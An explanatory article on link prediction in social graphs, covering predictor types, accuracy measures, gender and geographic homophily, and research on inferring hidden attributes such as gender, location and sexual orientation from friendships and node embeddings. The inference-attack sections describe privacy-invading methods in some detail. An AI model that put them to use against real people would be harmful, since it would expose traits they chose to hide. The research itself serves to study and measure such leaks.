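# Gender, geography and other sensitive attributes in link prediction on social graphs

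## What is a social graph, and how does software predict its missing links?

A social graph is a record of the ties between people, such as friendships on Facebook or co-authorships among scientists. Link prediction means working out which ties are missing from the record or will form next. Its most familiar use is suggesting friends. On Facebook, an AI system selects and ranks the people proposed to each user, according to Meta's page *Facebook People You May Know AI system*, last updated in December 2024.

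Social ties often correlate with gender, region or continent, which causes two problems for link prediction. A person's gender or home region can be inferred from the graph even after that information is deleted from the data. Software that learns from the graph may also suggest some groups' links more readily than others'.

In *Mixing patterns in networks*, Newman describes the simplest kind of network as a collection of points with lines between pairs of them. The points are called nodes, and the lines are called edges or links. In a social graph, a node is usually a person. Two people who share a link are neighbours, and a person's degree is their number of neighbours. A sensitive attribute is a trait, such as gender, region or continent, that should not cause people to be treated unequally.

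### The prediction task

Researchers test link predictors on links they already know about, because they cannot check a friend suggestion against friendships that do not exist yet. They hide some of the known links and train the predictor on the rest. The predictor then scores pairs of people who have no visible link, and the researchers rank those pairs by score. A good predictor puts the hidden links near the top.

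Studies test link predictors by hiding edges in different ways. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2004), in *The Link Prediction Problem for Social Networks*, split their data by date. They used the physics collaborations of 1994 to 1996 to predict which new pairs of physicists would write papers together from 1997 to 1999. Later studies mostly hide edges at random. Grover and Leskovec (2016), in *node2vec*, removed half of them, while Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders*, held back 10% for the final test and another 5% for tuning. Random hiding is convenient, but it tests a slightly different problem. Recovering edges missing from a finished graph is probably easier than forecasting new ones, which a friend-suggestion system has to do.

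The test also needs wrong answers, which are pairs with no link. Kipf and Welling drew these at random, one for each hidden link. This choice considerably affects how accurate a predictor appears.

### Four families of predictor

The simplest predictors count common neighbours, so two unlinked people who share five friends score 5. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg also tested refinements of this count. Jaccard's coefficient divides the number of shared friends by the number of people who are friends with either person, so that people with many friends do not score highly with everyone. The Adamic/Adar score weights each shared friend by 1 divided by the logarithm of that friend's degree, because a shared friend who has many friends is weaker evidence that two people will meet. With natural logarithms, a shared friend with 5 links adds 0.62 to the score, while one with 500 links adds only 0.16.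 These methods need no training, but they give a score of zero to any pair with no friend in common, whatever else the two people share.

Random-walk methods use a wider part of the graph. A simulated walker starts at one node and repeatedly steps to a neighbour, producing a sequence of nodes. In node2vec, Grover and Leskovec ran ten walks of length 80 from every node, then learned an embedding for each node, a list of 128 numbers that summarises its position in the graph. Training adjusts the lists until nodes that appear close together on the walks have a large dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry, then add up the results). Two settings, p and q, influence where the walker goes next. Suppose it has just moved from node t to node v. Going back to t has weight 1/p, moving to a neighbour of v that is also a neighbour of t has weight 1, and moving to a node two steps away from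 t has weight 1/q. With p = 4, q = 0.5 and one node of each kind available, the probabilities are 7.7%, 30.8% and 61.5%, so the walker tends to move away from where it started. A high q would keep it closer. To score a pair of people, Grover and Leskovec combined the two embeddings into one list and used that list to predict whether a link exists. Multiplying the embeddings entry by entry worked best.

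Matrix factorisation starts from a square table with a 1 wherever two people share a link and a 0 everywhere else. It gives each person a short list of numbers, chosen so that the dot product of two people's lists is close to the table's entry for that pair. A graph of 100 people has 4,950 pairs, but lists of eight numbers each contain only 800 numbers in total, which is too few to reproduce every entry, so the lists capture only the broad patterns. A pair with a 0 in the table but a high dot product is a candidate for a missing link. The method is related to counting common friends because, as Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg point out, the number of common neighbours is exactly the dot product of two people's full rows in the table. They used a compressed version of these rows to remove noise. Menon and Elkan (2011), in *Link Prediction via Matrix Factorization*, trained the lists on the prediction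 task itself and predicted links better than popular scores that involve no such training.

A graph neural network builds each node's embedding from those of its neighbours. In Kipf and Welling's model, every node begins with a list of features, such as the words in a document or the entries in a profile. The network replaces each node's list with a weighted sum of its own list and its neighbours' lists, in which high-degree neighbours count for less. It multiplies the result by a table of learned weights, sets negative numbers to zero, and then combines neighbours' lists once more with a second table of weights. After these two rounds, the embedding is 16 numbers long and reflects a person's friends and friends of friends. The score for a pair is the dot product of the two embeddings, converted to a probability by the function 1/(1 + e^−x), so that a dot product of 0 becomes 0.5 and 3 becomes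 0.95. On three citation graphs, the model did no better than older embedding methods when it had only the graph. It did much better than they did once it also had the features, which the older methods could not use. On a social graph, those features might include the sensitive attribute itself or a close proxy for it.

### Measuring accuracy

The usual score for a link predictor is AUC, the area under the ROC curve. AUC is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true link a higher score than a randomly chosen non-link, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. Most pairs of people have no link, and Menon and Elkan, in the poster for *Link prediction via matrix factorization*, say AUC is popular because it does not depend on the ratio of non-links to links.

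Users, however, see only the top of the list. Precision at k is the share of true links among the k pairs with the highest scores. Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg set k to the number of new collaborations that actually formed. Random guesses were right between 0.15% and 0.48% of the time, depending on the field of physics. Several of their scoring methods were right 40 to 50 times as often, but most of the predictions were still wrong. Predictors can also give each person a separate list, which is closer to how a social network works. In *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026) had their predictors recommend ten new connections to each person.

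A method's AUC can be a poor guide to how accurate the top of its ranking is. *Evaluating Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction* (Li, Shomer and colleagues, 2023) compares all four families under the same conditions. It reports Hits@50, the share of true links that score above the 50th-highest-scoring non-link, which, like precision at k, depends on the top of the ranking. Its results on ogbl-collab, a large co-authorship graph, include the following:

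| Predictor | AUC (%) | Hits@50 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Common neighbours | 82.8 | 61.4 |
| node2vec | 96.2 | 49.1 |
| Matrix factorisation | 83.8 | 41.8 |
| Graph neural network (GCN) | 97.9 | 55.0 |

Counting common neighbours ranks last on AUC but first on Hits@50, because almost none of the random unlinked pairs shared a neighbour. A true link with at least one shared neighbour therefore scores higher than nearly all of those pairs, while a true link with none can only tie with them at zero. The method's AUC of 82.8% implies that about a third of the true links had no shared neighbour. The neural network can distinguish many of these links from random pairs, which raises its AUC but does not improve the top of its list.

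So a high AUC against random non-links is weak evidence that a predictor makes good suggestions. This applies to the original node2vec result, an AUC of 0.968 on a Facebook friendship graph, compared with 0.810 for common neighbours. Li and colleagues propose a harder test, in which each true link is ranked only against non-links that involve one of the same two people and that simple scores rate as plausible. This is much closer to the real task of choosing among the likely candidates for one particular user.

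### Homophily and a running example

*FairDrop* (Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues, 2021) defines homophily as the principle that similar users interact at a higher rate than dissimilar ones. For a sensitive attribute, this means that people with the same value link more often than they would by chance.

In an example social graph of 100 people, 60 are in group A and 40 are in group B. The groups could be two genders or two regions. A link between two people in the same group is a same-group link, and any other link is a cross-group link. A link's group pair is the combination of groups at its two ends.

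| Group pair | Possible pairs | Actual links | Link rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–A | 1,770 | 177 | 10% |
| B–B | 780 | 39 | 5% |
| A–B | 2,400 | 120 | 5% |
| All | 4,950 | 336 | 6.8% |

Of the graph's 336 links, 120 (36%) are cross-group. If links connected pairs of people at random, the expected share would be 48%, because 2,400 of the 4,950 possible pairs are cross-group. The graph is therefore homophilous.

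The standard answer is the assortativity coefficient, which Newman defines in a way that comes, for friendships, to

r = (S − E) / (1 − E)

where S is the share of links that are same-group and E is the share that would be same-group if every link kept its two ends but the ends paired up at random. To get E, take each group's share of all link ends, square it, and add up the squares. A value of 0 means that links ignore the attribute, and 1 means that every link is same-group. The value is negative when cross-group links are more common than chance would give.

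In the example, S is 216/336, or 0.643. The 336 links have 672 ends. Group A has 474 of them (70.5%), counting two for each A–A link and one for each A–B link, and group B has the other 29.5%. E is the sum of the squares of these two shares, or 0.584. Assortativity is therefore (0.643 − 0.584) / (1 − 0.584), or about 0.14.

Newman's baseline pairs link ends at random. With E at 0.584, this would make about 42% of links cross-group, compared with the 48% baseline above. The baselines differ because people in group A have more links, averaging 7.9 each against 4.95 in group B. Assortativity takes that difference in degree as given and measures only how far same-group linking departs from random pairing.

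A single number for homophily also doesn't show which group the homophily comes from. In this graph, all of it comes from the extra links inside group A. A person in group B has a 5% chance of a link with any other person, whichever group that person belongs to. The average member of group B has three neighbours in group A and fewer than two in their own group.

The example also shows that a predictor can beat guessing on accuracy measures while leaving group B out of its top-ranked pairs. Suppose a researcher hides all 336 links from a crude predictor that uses only each person's group and the three link rates. It gives every A–A pair a score of 0.10 and every other pair a score of 0.05. Its AUC is 0.59, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Its precision at 100 would be about 10%, against 6.8% for pairs picked at random. But the first 1,770 pairs on its list are all A–A.

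Assortativity varies widely across real graphs. Marey and colleagues report 0.06 for gender in a Facebook friendship graph, 0.10 for gender in a co-authorship graph and 0.81 for political leaning among American political blogs. The example's 0.14 is a little above both gender figures and far below the political one.

Gender and continent became the usual test attributes largely because later papers reused the attributes of earlier ones. *DeBayes* (Buyl and De Bie, 2020), which introduced a method for removing sensitive attributes from node embeddings, used gender in a graph of film ratings and continent in a graph of computer scientists' co-authorships. Spinelli and colleagues then reused the co-authorship graph and added gender in a Facebook friendship graph. Later work on friendship graphs also used region.

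## How strongly do gender and geography shape who connects with whom?

In measured social networks, geography usually shapes friendships far more strongly than gender does, though the effect of gender varies widely between countries. The earliest network studies, reviewed in McPherson (2001), found substantial homophily by sex among schoolchildren, college students and residents of small neighbourhoods. Researchers can now use social networking sites to make similar measurements across whole countries.

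### Friendships between women and men

Bailey, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Gender Social Ties around the World*, used 1.38 trillion ties among 1.8 billion Facebook users in nearly 200 countries and territories. For each person, they calculated the share of women among that person's closest friends in the same country, usually the closest 200. Facebook's own model of tie strength supplied the ranking. They then defined the cross-gender friending ratio for a place as

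ratio = (average share of women among men's friends) / (average share of women among women's friends)

If women make up 30% of men's friends and 60% of women's friends, the ratio of the first share to the second is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means men and women have the same share of female friends, and lower ratios mean more segregation.

Bailey and colleagues report a ratio of 0.83 for Kenya and 0.35 for India. The Economist's *Can men and women be just friends?* (2025) uses the same data and gives 0.67 for Nigeria, 0.5 to 0.6 for most Western countries, and about 0.1 for Libya, Iraq and Egypt. About half of the variation across the world's regions lies within countries. For example, the former East Germany is less segregated than the former West.

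The ratio is closely related to assortativity. The ratio divides one share by the other, while assortativity with two groups is the difference between the two shares, provided every link counts equally. In the 100-person example, people in group A make up 74.7% of the neighbours of people in A and 60.6% of the neighbours of people in B, so the graph's assortativity is 0.14. For the same graph, the ratio is about 0.81 if the women are group A and about 0.64 if they are group B.

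The ratio tends to be lower where women are a minority of users, even if assortativity is the same. Bailey and colleagues divide by women's share to control for the gender mix, but this fully controls for it only when the ratio is 1. Comparisons between countries with very different gender mixes therefore need some caution.

If women and men have equal numbers of link ends, a ratio R corresponds to an assortativity of roughly (1 − R)/(1 + R). That gives 0.09 for Kenya, 0.25 to 0.33 for most Western countries, 0.49 for India and 0.82 for a country with a ratio of 0.1. The two gender test graphs described earlier have assortativities of 0.06 and 0.10, which are closer to Kenya's than to a typical Western country's.

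### Close friends and distant ones

Bailey and colleagues conclude that people's strongest ties show less gender homophily than their peripheral ones. They suggest that many of the closest ties are to family members, whom people do not choose by gender as they might choose friends.

In the four countries plotted (the United States, India, France and Kenya), gender segregation is generally lowest among the very closest friends and highest somewhere within the top 25. It then falls as the circle widens to 300 friends, most in Kenya and least in India. This pattern probably explains why NYU Stern's *Gender and Friendship*, a summary of the same research, describes homophily as strongest among the closest friends, a claim that depends on how many friends count as close.

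How gender segregation varies with the closeness of a tie also depends on age. *Gender homophily in online dyadic and triadic relationships* (2016) analysed about 10 million users of Tuenti, a Spanish social network on which 45% of users were aged 14 to 20. The cross-gender ratio calculated from its results is 0.86 for all friends, 0.78 for friends who exchanged messages, and 0.72 for the one friend each person messaged most. Closer ties were more segregated, even for the most-messaged friend, possibly because most teenagers have no spouse or children to message. That friend was a woman for 77% of female users and 56% of male users.

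### Why other studies found less

Several other studies found little gender homophily, or found it mainly among women. Thelwall, in *Homophily in MySpace*, found none in 2,567 pairs of members, each a person with a public profile and a friend who had commented on it. Psylla, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Gender in Social Network Organization*, followed 166 women and 601 men at a Danish technical university. On Facebook and in person, women had more same-gender ties than expected by chance, but men showed a clear same-gender preference only in phone contact. The excess of ties between women was greatest among weak links. The researchers caution that the women's behavior may partly reflect being a minority rather than their gender.

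Psylla and colleagues compared the real network with versions in which they had shuffled the students' gender labels. Such a baseline matters a great deal in a group this lopsided, because a raw share of same-gender ties is hard to interpret without one. On Twitter, for example, *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media* (2012) found that 63% of ties between people who mentioned each other were same-gender. This would be an assortativity of 0.26 if each gender had half of the link ends, but random pairing alone would produce 62.5% if one gender had three quarters of them.

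*The Anatomy of the Facebook Social Graph* (2011), which covered the whole site, reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with Bailey's. It found that women made up 51.8% of women's friends and 51.3% of men's. Dividing the men's figure by the women's gives a ratio of 0.99, whereas 95% of American counties in the 2025 data have ratios between 0.55 and 0.67.

Part of the gap comes from how the two studies average. The 2011 study weighted every link equally, so people with many friends counted for more. Bailey and colleagues weighted every person equally and kept only the closest friends. On Tuenti, where women with few friends were the most homophilous, women's share of female friends exceeded men's by 4 percentage points when links were weighted equally and by 8 when people were.

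But a gap of half a percentage point is still very small when doubled. The Tuenti study suggests that Facebook's users were older and had more friends than Tuenti's, which could explain the difference between those two sites but not between Facebook in 2011 and Facebook in 2025. Bailey and colleagues do not discuss the earlier result, but their ratios for Western countries agree with older offline surveys cited in the Tuenti study. In those surveys, 65% of men's friends and 70% of women's were of the same gender, which gives a ratio of 0.5.

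### Geography

The same 2011 study found that 84.2% of Facebook friendships were between people in the same country. If the link ends had been paired at random, the figure would have been about 9%. Assortativity was therefore about 0.83 for country, compared with 0.005 for gender in the same graph. The study took each person's country from their most recent internet connection, which misplaced some travellers, but this could hardly affect the result.

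The study also found groups of countries with many friendships between them, including the Nordic countries, South America, and North Africa with the Middle East. Since nearly every country lies within one continent, at least about 84% of friendships must also be within a continent. Assortativity by continent need not be higher than assortativity by country, because random pairing would also produce more links within continents than within countries.

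Within a single country, geography has a weaker but still substantial effect. Fu, Xie and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting Social Status via Social Networks*, studied users of Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, across 34 regions. Among pairs of users who followed each other, 53.0% lived in the same region, compared with 38.1% of pairs where only one followed the other and 24.0% where neither did. The 24.0% figure is high for 34 regions because about half the users lived in Beijing or Shanghai.

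*Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks* (Asikainen, Iñiguez and colleagues, 2018) gives enough detail to put three more gender networks on the same scale. The values below are calculated from the published shares of links. The Weibo value is approximate because it uses unconnected pairs as the baseline.

| Network | Attribute | Assortativity |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook friendships, 2011 | Gender | 0.005 |
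| Tuenti friendships | Gender | 0.04 |
| Mobile phone calls in a European country | Gender | 0.08 |
| Friendships on Last.fm, a music site | Gender | 0.15 |
| Contacts in a primary school | Gender | 0.26 |
| Mutual followers on Sina Weibo | Region of China | 0.38 |
| Facebook friendships, 2011 | Country | 0.83 |

The figure for gender comes close to the figure for country only in places such as Libya and Egypt. Thelwall's MySpace sample showed significant homophily by country but none by gender, which is consistent with the Facebook graph.

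### Preference and opportunity

Homophily can arise without anyone preferring their own group. Asikainen and colleagues distinguish choice homophily, which comes from people's preferences about whom to connect with, from induced homophily, which comes from limits on whom they can meet. For example, a person in Nairobi mostly befriends other Kenyans because those are the people nearby, even if they have no preference for Kenyans.

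Gender is different, because families and neighbourhoods contain both women and men. Some settings, such as single-sex schools and workplaces dominated by one gender, still offer fewer chances to meet the other gender. Bailey and colleagues found a correlation of −0.75 between a country's friending ratio and the gap between men's and women's participation in the labour force. The Economist suggests that workplaces give women and men a chance to talk, which is plausible. Social norms that keep women out of work could also discourage friendships with men directly, and a correlation across countries cannot separate the two explanations.

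The size and activity of each group also affect who has the chance to connect with whom. *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities* (Sajjadi, Martin-Gutierrez and Karimi, 2024) estimates preference after allowing for how many link ends each group has. Its measure, h, is 0.5 when people have no preference and higher when they favour their own group. Among computer scientists and physicists, it finds that the preference for co-authors of the same gender was small and declined over time. Assortativity did not show this decline, because women's share of authors was changing too.

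### How friends of friends enlarge a preference

Triadic closure means that two people with a friend in common become friends themselves, completing a triangle. It can turn a modest preference into a larger pattern. Asikainen and colleagues show how with a simple model of two groups, which repeats these steps:

1. Pick a person at random.
2. Introduce them to a friend of a friend with probability c, or otherwise to anyone at random.
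3. Form a link with probability s if the two are in the same group, or 1 − s if they are not.
4. If a link forms, delete one of the first person's existing links at random.

Suppose the groups are equal in size and s is 0.7. If all meetings are random (c = 0), the share of links within groups settles at 70%. Now suppose half of the meetings are with friends of friends. When 70% of links are within groups, a friend of a friend is in one's own group with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, because the two steps can both stay inside the group or both cross. This raises the overall share of meetings within groups from 50% to 54%. After the preference acts on these meetings, 73% of new links are within groups, which makes the next meetings even more likely to be within the group. The share of links within groups eventually settles at 75%. Assortativity rises from 0.40 to 0.50, although nobody's preference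 has changed. Software that suggests friends of friends can have the same effect.

In this model, closure amplifies homophily only if people have some preference for their own group. When s is 0.5, existing homophily fades unless the groups are already completely separate. The amplification is also weak when homophily is weak. If 52% of links are same-group, only 50.1% of friends of friends are same-group, compared with 82% when 90% of links are same-group.

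This is probably why closure changes the estimates more for politics than for gender. Asikainen and colleagues fitted the model to real networks, first assuming no closure, then assuming that every meeting was with a friend of a friend. For political blogs, the estimated s fell from about 0.9 to 0.66. For women in the phone network, it fell only from 0.555 to 0.540, and for men it rose slightly.

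Triadic closure, which links friends of friends, can reduce segregation, but by less than linking people at random. In a graph with two equal groups and 75% same-group links, 37.5% of randomly chosen friends of friends belong to the other group. That is above the current 25% share of cross-group links but below the 50% expected from random linking. *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation* (2022) proves a more general result that closing triangles in a homophilous network improves integration in absolute terms but worsens it relative to simply adding a link.

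Sajjadi and colleagues found that closure barely affected their estimates of preference in simulated homophilous networks. But their simulated people accept friends of friends regardless of group, while those in Asikainen's model apply their preference to friends of friends too. The size of the amplification therefore depends on whether real people remain selective about friends of friends, which cannot be determined from either simulation. On Tuenti, all-male triangles were 38% more common than expected by chance and all-female ones 27% more common, far larger excesses than for single links. Closure combined with preference could explain this, but so could shared membership of groups such as boys' football teams.

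### What an observed graph cannot reveal

Very different preferences can produce the same graph. In the model above, 75% same-group links could come from s = 0.7 with half of all meetings through friends, or from s = 0.75 with no meetings through friends. They could also come from people who have no preference but spend most of their time in segregated settings. Asikainen and colleagues therefore stress that any estimate of preference from a single snapshot of the graph depends on an assumed model of how the links formed.

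Which group appears to have a preference can depend on the model. For the 100-person example, the formula of Sajjadi and colleagues gives h = 0.58, a mild preference that it assigns equally to both groups. But only group A links to its own members at a raised rate, so one could also say that only group A has a preference. Group averages also hide monophily, which is how much people vary in which group they prefer as friends.

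Knowing the order in which links formed helps explain gender patterns in friendships, but it isn't enough. Tuenti was open only to people with an invitation, so a user's first friend was usually the person who had invited them. That friend was a woman for 72% of women and a man for 55% of men. The data contain no rejected invitations, so it is unclear whether women invited other women more often or were more willing to accept invitations from women.

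## How can a hidden attribute be read from the graph?

Deleting the gender or region column from a social graph does not hide the attribute, because the remaining links still correlate with it. Attribute inference means predicting a person's undisclosed attribute from the graph or from embeddings built on it. Usually only some users show the attribute on their profiles. The person attempting the inference, called the attacker in security research, uses those profiles to learn how the attribute relates to the links or embeddings, then predicts it for the other users.

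The attribute can leak from the graph itself, from node embeddings that someone publishes, or from the friend suggestions that a link predictor makes.

### What a person's friends reveal

In the 100-person example, members of group A average 7.9 links and 75% A neighbours, compared with about 5 links and 61% for members of group B. The number and mix of a person's friends therefore both give information about that person's group.

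Suppose someone hides their group but visibly has eight friends, six in A and two in B. Bayes' rule compares how likely this pattern is for a member of each group, then takes the sizes of the groups into account. If links form independently at the rates given earlier, the figures are:

| | If the person is in A | If the person is in B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exactly six friends in A | 16.9% | 4.9% |
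| Chance of exactly two friends in B | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| Group's share of the population | 60% | 40% |
| Product of the three | 2.82% | 0.54% |

The probability that the person is in A is 2.82 / (2.82 + 0.54), or 84%. Without knowing about the friends, an attacker would put it at 60%. The two friends in B make no difference, because everyone links to group B at the same 5% rate. But the total number of friends matters a lot. An attacker who considered only the six-to-two split, and ignored that eight friends is a lot for a member of B, would estimate just 68%.

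By the same calculation, someone with three friends in A and two in B has a 63% chance of being in B, even though most of their friends are in A, because three friends in A is typical for group B and low for group A. Applied to everyone, the method would be right about 77% of the time (85% for members of A and 65% for members of B), compared with 60% for guessing A every time. So even with an assortativity of only 0.14, the graph can reveal a substantial amount about group membership when the groups also differ in degree.

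A real attacker would have to estimate the link rates from users who disclose their group. The survey *Privacy in Social Media* (2018) describes several earlier attacks of this kind, some of which use naive Bayes, a classifier that multiplies pieces of evidence together as if they were independent.

### Why friends of friends can reveal more

A person's friends are weak evidence of a hidden attribute when homophily is weak, as it often is for gender. Altenburger and Ugander showed in *Monophily in social networks introduces similarity among friends-of-friends* (2018) that gender can still be inferred from friends of friends, an idea they had also described in *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender* (2017). This is possible because of monophily, which means that people vary in which group they prefer as friends by more than homophily explains. For example, some men have mostly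 male friends and others mostly female friends, but an average over all men hides this difference.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a network has equal numbers of women and men. Half the people of each gender prefer women as friends, and 80% of their friends are women. The other half prefer men, and 20% of their friends are women.

1. On average, women and men both have 50% female friends. There is no homophily, so a friend's gender says nothing about one's own.
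2. People who prefer women are four times as likely to befriend a given woman as people who prefer men are. They therefore make up 80% of her friends.
3. Women are 80% of those friends' friends, but only 20% of her remaining friends' friends.
4. Among her friends of friends, the share of women is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. For a man, it is 32%.

Real preferences vary much less than this. Altenburger and Ugander measure monophily with φ. People's underlying preferences for their own gender have variance φh(1 − h), where h is the average preference. At Amherst College, women made up 55% of women's friends and 49% of men's, and φ was 0.04 for both genders. The standard deviation of people's preferences was therefore about 10 percentage points, larger than the 6-point difference between women and men, so a person's mix of friends depends more on individual taste than on gender.

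Without any homophily, preferences that vary this much would make women about 52% of a woman's friends of friends and 48% of a man's. This 4-point gap is easier to detect than the 6-point gap among direct friends because, for someone with 100 friends, the friends' individual tastes largely average out, leaving random variation of roughly 1 point. This estimate assumes that the friends' tastes are independent, but real friends often belong to the same teams and clubs, so the advantage is probably smaller in practice.

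### Testing the friends-of-friends method

Altenburger and Ugander studied Facebook networks from 97 American colleges, collected in September 2005, when most users were students. In every network, preferences varied significantly more than chance and homophily could explain. They then erased the gender of randomly chosen users and tried to recover it with four methods. They also ran the methods on simulated networks, including some with monophily but no homophily.

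| Method | Evidence it uses | Result with monophily alone |
|---|---|---|
| One-hop majority vote | Share of each gender among friends | No predictive power |
| ZGL | Random walks from users of known gender | No predictive power |
| Two-hop majority vote | Share of each gender among friends of friends, weighted by the number of shared friends | Strong |
| LINK | A learned weight for each possible friend | Strong |

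In the college networks, the two methods based on direct friends performed poorly, and two-hop voting had a considerably higher AUC than one-hop voting. Homophily explained much of the variation between colleges in how well one-hop voting worked, while monophily explained much of the variation for two-hop voting. Results were similar in friendship surveys from American high schools.

LINK does not look directly at friends of friends, so its place among the two-hop methods needs some explanation. It gives the classifier a person's whole row of the table of links, and the classifier learns what a link to each particular individual implies. In Altenburger and Ugander's naive Bayes version, with equal numbers of women and men, each friend multiplies the odds that the person is a woman by

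(the friend's known female friends + 1) / (the friend's known male friends + 1)

A friend with 30 known female friends and 10 known male friends multiplies the odds that a person is female by 31/11, or about 2.8. The formula does not use the friend's own gender, so hiding it would not make the person's gender harder to infer.

The advantage of two-hop voting also depends on the metric. At MIT, one-hop voting did better when the researchers classified people with a fixed cutoff based on the college's gender ratio. Two-hop voting still had the higher AUC, which suggests that the cutoff was badly placed for it. More generally, the study excluded users who had not disclosed their gender and hid the gender of randomly chosen users among the rest. Its results may not apply to people who choose to hide their gender, because their friendships may be different.

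Links made gender easier to predict on Pokec, a large Slovak social network. According to *Large Scale Learning on Non-Homophilous Graphs* (2021), the data cover 1.6 million users, and only 44.5% of links are same-gender. In *Rethinking the Graph Polynomial Filter via Positive and Negative Coupling Analysis* (2024), a neural network that used only profile features identified gender with 62.4% accuracy, while five graph neural networks that also used the links reached 80.7% to 82.8%. The graph neural networks can learn separate weights for friends, friends of friends and more distant people, so they can use monophily. Some of the gain may instead come from Pokec users' slight tendency to befriend the other gender.

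### What published embeddings reveal

An organisation might share node embeddings instead of the graph, because they take less space and other software can use them directly. An attacker can then train an ordinary classifier on the embeddings of users who disclose an attribute and use it to predict the attribute for everyone else.

Representation bias measures how well a classifier can predict the hidden attribute from the graph. It is usually the classifier's AUC on people it did not see in training, where 0.5 means it does no better than chance. With several regions, one can calculate an AUC for each region against the rest and average them.

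If embeddings of the 100-person graph preserved only each person's number of friends in A, representation bias would already be about 0.84. The measure depends on the classifier. A low value means that one classifier failed to predict the attribute, but a more flexible one might still succeed, so a low value doesn't show that a method has removed the attribute from the embeddings.

Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar (2020), in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Graph Embedding*, tested the attack on two social graphs. The hidden attribute was gender in a graph of 4,039 Facebook accounts, and location (18 possible values) in a graph of 7,624 users of the music site Last.fm in Asian countries. They built embeddings with node2vec and with DeepWalk, an earlier random-walk method, and tried three kinds of classifier on each. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the classifier's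 guesses of a value that are right) with recall (the share of people with that value that it finds).

| Embedding method | Gender (Facebook) | Location (Last.fm) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk | 0.57–0.59 | 0.61–0.65 |
| node2vec | 0.57–0.61 | 0.80–0.83 |

The location result is strong evidence of a leak, because a score of 0.83 across 18 places would be very hard to reach by guessing. The score rose to 0.86 when the attacker knew the locations of 50% of users instead of 30%.

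The gender result is much less convincing. *Group Property Inference Attacks Against Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports a gender split of 38.7% to 61.3% in what appears to be the same Facebook data. Always guessing the larger gender would give an F1 score between about 0.38 and 0.61, depending on how the score is averaged over the two genders. The classifiers may therefore have learned little or nothing about gender, and giving them more users' genders barely helped. The difference between location and gender is plausible because random-walk embeddings reflect closeness in the graph, and users who are close in the graph share a location more reliably than a gender.

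Embeddings can also reveal links. In a separate experiment on citation graphs, Duddu and colleagues trained a model on part of a graph and used it to reconstruct links elsewhere from embeddings alone. The model predicted whether two nodes were linked with 91% and 93% accuracy on two of the graphs and 57% on a third, compared with 50% for guessing. If social graphs behave like the first two, keeping the graph secret offers little protection once its embeddings are published, because an attacker can rebuild much of the graph and then use the methods above.

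### Does access to a trained model help?

An attacker with black-box access can send data to a model and see its predictions, but can't see its embeddings or inner workings. Olatunji, Hizber and colleagues (2023) found that this access generally revealed no more than ordinary methods for filling in missing values (*Does Black-box Attribute Inference Attacks on Graph Neural Networks Constitute Privacy Risk?*).

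The basic method, feature propagation, does not use the model. It fills in each missing value with a random guess, repeatedly updates the guess from the neighbours' values, and resets the known values after every round. The black-box version also sends the filled-in data to the model and keeps the guesses that produce the most confident predictions, on the assumption that predictions are more confident when the input is correct.

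For attributes with two values, model access made the results worse by up to 4 percentage points when the attacker knew none of the sensitive values. With only 100 target nodes in each dataset, that gap is weak evidence of a real difference. When the attacker already knew half of the sensitive values, model access improved feature propagation by as much as 21% on a citation graph.

Olatunji and colleagues also found that the links made no noticeable difference for two-valued attributes, except on Facebook. An attacker without the real graph could do just as well by linking nodes with similar features. Of the three datasets with such attributes, only Facebook recorded real friendships. The others were a citation graph and a graph of credit-card users linked by similar payment behaviour, so the finding does not necessarily conflict with the evidence that links reveal gender. Feature propagation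 is also badly suited to detecting monophily because it updates each person from direct neighbours.

The study does not contradict Duddu's location result, because it measures how much a model's predictions add to what an attacker can already infer from the data. The attacker can often infer a lot from the data alone. In addition, the models classified nodes rather than suggesting links.

### Inferring several attributes at once

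An attacker may not know the sensitive attributes of anyone in the target graph. *Taipan* (Song and Palanisamy, 2026) showed that the attacker can still infer them by training a model on an auxiliary graph, where people's attributes are visible, and applying it to the target. The attack does not require access to any model trained on the target graph.

They tested the attack on Pokec users from two parts of Slovakia, about 67,000 in each. It inferred region, gender and age together, treating each as having two values. When the auxiliary and target graphs came from the same part of the country, the average AUC over the three attributes was between 0.71 and 0.80, depending on the type of graph neural network. The attack got all three attributes right for 47% to 57% of people, compared with 18% to 22% for random guesses that matched each attribute's overall frequencies.

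Separate models for each attribute had a similar or higher average AUC (0.77 to 0.83) but inferred all three attributes correctly for fewer people (41% to 49%). The joint method is therefore better at inferring a complete profile, but not consistently better at inferring individual attributes.

The attack was weaker when the auxiliary graph came from the other part of Slovakia. Average AUC fell to 0.64–0.66, and the share of people for whom the attack inferred all three attributes correctly fell to 32–35%, compared with 19% for random guessing. The attack generally worked better on people with many friends and on people whose friends shared their attributes.

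The attack used more than 200 other profile features as well as links, so these figures don't measure what links alone reveal. They are also averages across attributes, so they don't show how much of the leak concerns gender. When both graphs came from the same area, the AUC was 11 to 26 points higher for the easiest attribute to infer than for the hardest, so an average of 0.75 could include one attribute that the attack inferred poorly.

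### People who disclose nothing

Even someone who leaves every profile field blank or never joins the network can have personal facts inferred about them. A set of these inferred facts is called a shadow profile. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer, 2014) distinguishes partial shadow profiles, which cover members who keep information private, from full ones, which cover people without an account. Full profiles are built from the contact lists that members upload from their phones and email accounts.

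Sarigol and colleagues tested whether partial profiles could be filled in from the graph, using 3.4 million public accounts on Friendster, an early social network. About a million members had stated a romantic interest in women, men or both. The researchers hid the details of some of these members, then predicted their gender and sexual orientation from the people up to three links away. Homosexual women made up about 2% of the million. At best, 60% of the people the classifier labelled as homosexual women were labelled correctly, and it found only 2% to 4% of the women in this category. Most of them could not be identified this way, but a few were exposed with fairly high confidence.

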